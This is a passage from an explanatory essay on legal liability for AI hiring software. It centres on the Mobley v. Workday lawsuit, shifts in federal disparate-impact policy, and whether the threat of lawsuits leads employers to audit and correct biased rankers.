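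Discrimination law mainly covers employers, so Mobley had to explain why a software company should be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated to its software the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She decided only that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could support this theory, and nobody has yet proved them. A footnote in Donoho's article wrongly presents her decision as a finding that the tool was an agent.

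The agent theory matters for effective challenge because the vendor controls the model. When only employers are liable, each of a vendor's 400 customers bears part of the risk, and none can change the shared code. A vendor that is itself liable has a reason to test and retune the model for all of them. Colorado's new law follows similar reasoning in state discrimination cases. It requires courts to divide fault between vendor and employer, and it voids contract terms under which one pays for the other's discrimination. But a vendor is liable only for uses it intended, documented or marketed, so it may be tempted to describe those uses narrowly.

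In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a *collective action*, which people have to join individually. In Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers invited anyone who had applied through Workday at age 40 or over since 24 September 2020 to join by 7 March 2026, and more than 15,000 people did.

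A ruling in June 2026 widened the case. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the judge let the plaintiffs use California's employment law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because they allege that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also refused to drop a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy that could disadvantage people with disabilities or illnesses, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The travel company's ranker had much the same fault, but it disadvantaged women.

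The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to bring the other claims as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that each employer configures the software differently. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

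Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. If the judge agrees, candidate-level review will have helped a vendor resist a group lawsuit even if the recruiters corrected nothing. The plaintiffs rely on the same reasoning as model-level review. They reply that Workday used common screening logic for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that logic has an adverse impact.

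### Federal policy on disparate impact

The plaintiffs rely heavily on *disparate impact*, the legal doctrine that makes an employer liable for unjustified adverse impact even if nobody intended to discriminate. Until recently, the federal government supported applying this doctrine to hiring software. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief in favour of letting Mobley's case proceed.

President Trump reversed that policy. An executive order of April 2025 instructed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based solely on disparate impact. In a later episode of Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the lawyer Jerry Maatman describes the order as outlawing the theory, at least for the EEOC. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and a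 president cannot repeal a statute by order. States can also still enforce their own laws.

Employers are therefore now more likely to face trouble from private lawyers and state officials than from federal investigators. Sonderling and Gavoor had relied on government investigations being among the things companies most want to avoid. An applicant with a disparate-impact complaint now has to find a lawyer who will collect the data and pay an expert, which the EEOC might once have done for her.

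### Whether liability encourages testing

Liability gives an employer a reason to find faults before a plaintiff does. Ignorance of a disparity is not a defence to a disparate-impact claim. An employer that has tested its ranker can correct a fault early or show that the ranking is job-related. National Law Review's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Bias in Employment Decision-Making* (2025), written by lawyers at Ogletree, warns that courts may treat a score as part of the hiring decision even when a person approves it. It advises employers to strengthen their defence by keeping records of job-relatedness, the alternatives they considered and why recruiters followed or overrode the software.

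But a test also creates evidence that plaintiffs can use. A report that gives an impact ratio of 0.75 helps prove their case. A report that identifies an equally valid alternative with a ratio of 0.89 helps more, if the employer kept the old version anyway. Missing data, however, can help a defendant. The records Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, as Workday points out. The judge has not ruled on this argument, and there are good reasons to keep age out of a hiring system. Still, other companies may notice that 15,000 people have an age claim but no age data to support it.

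Lawyers try to resolve the conflict with *privilege*, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. The Ogletree lawyers recommend that counsel direct every significant audit, and that the employer write any public summary separately once it has agreed on corrections. With this protection, a nervous employer may run tests it would otherwise avoid. But the arrangement also lets a lawyer, whose job is to protect the employer, decide what the reviewer examines and who reads her findings. A privileged report that never reaches the people who run the ranker is no more useful than the one in the retailer's file. Privilege also doesn't hide the underlying records, from which a plaintiff's expert can calculate the same ratio. An employer that wants to use the audit in its defence will generally have to disclose it.

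A simple calculation shows when fear of a lawsuit would lead to a review. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that a ranker has an unlawful fault, which would cost the employer $2 million if applicants sued and won. If they would do so 5 per cent of the time, ignoring the matter has an expected cost of

0.5 × 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $50,000

A review that would find any such fault costs $30,000 and a correction costs $20,000, so reviewing and correcting costs $40,000 on average, and is worth it. If the employer instead finds a fault and leaves it, and the report triples the applicants' chance of winning, the employer's expected cost rises to $180,000. If the original chance of a successful lawsuit is only 2 per cent, ignoring the matter has an expected cost of $20,000, which is less than the cost of the review.

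Liability encourages testing only if lawsuits are likely enough and the employer is willing to act on what it finds. Few applicants have sued so far. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that experts think one reason may be that many applicants do not know employers use AI software. Colorado's notices could lead to more lawsuits by telling them, even though the law gives applicants no new right to sue. The federal retreat makes lawsuits less likely.

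Fear of liability can also discourage employers from correcting a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. An employer that retunes its ranker after seeing the ratios might worry about a similar claim. But the court accepted that employers may consider how to design a test to be fair to everyone before they give it. Removing months out of work as an input for future applicants is therefore probably safer than canceling last month's results and ranking the same people again.

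Lawmakers can change these incentives by giving credit for a good review. Colorado's repealed act would have offered a defence to companies that found and cured their own violations while following a recognised risk framework. The new law has no equivalent, and complying with it is no defence to a discrimination claim. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, go further than most by making evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination case. The quality of the tests, how recent they are, what they found and how the employer responded are also relevant. A California employer that discovers the deduction for employment breaks and removes it within a month can show a court both the test and the correction. If the employer takes no action, the plaintiff can use the test report as evidence against it. An employer that never tested has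 to explain why.
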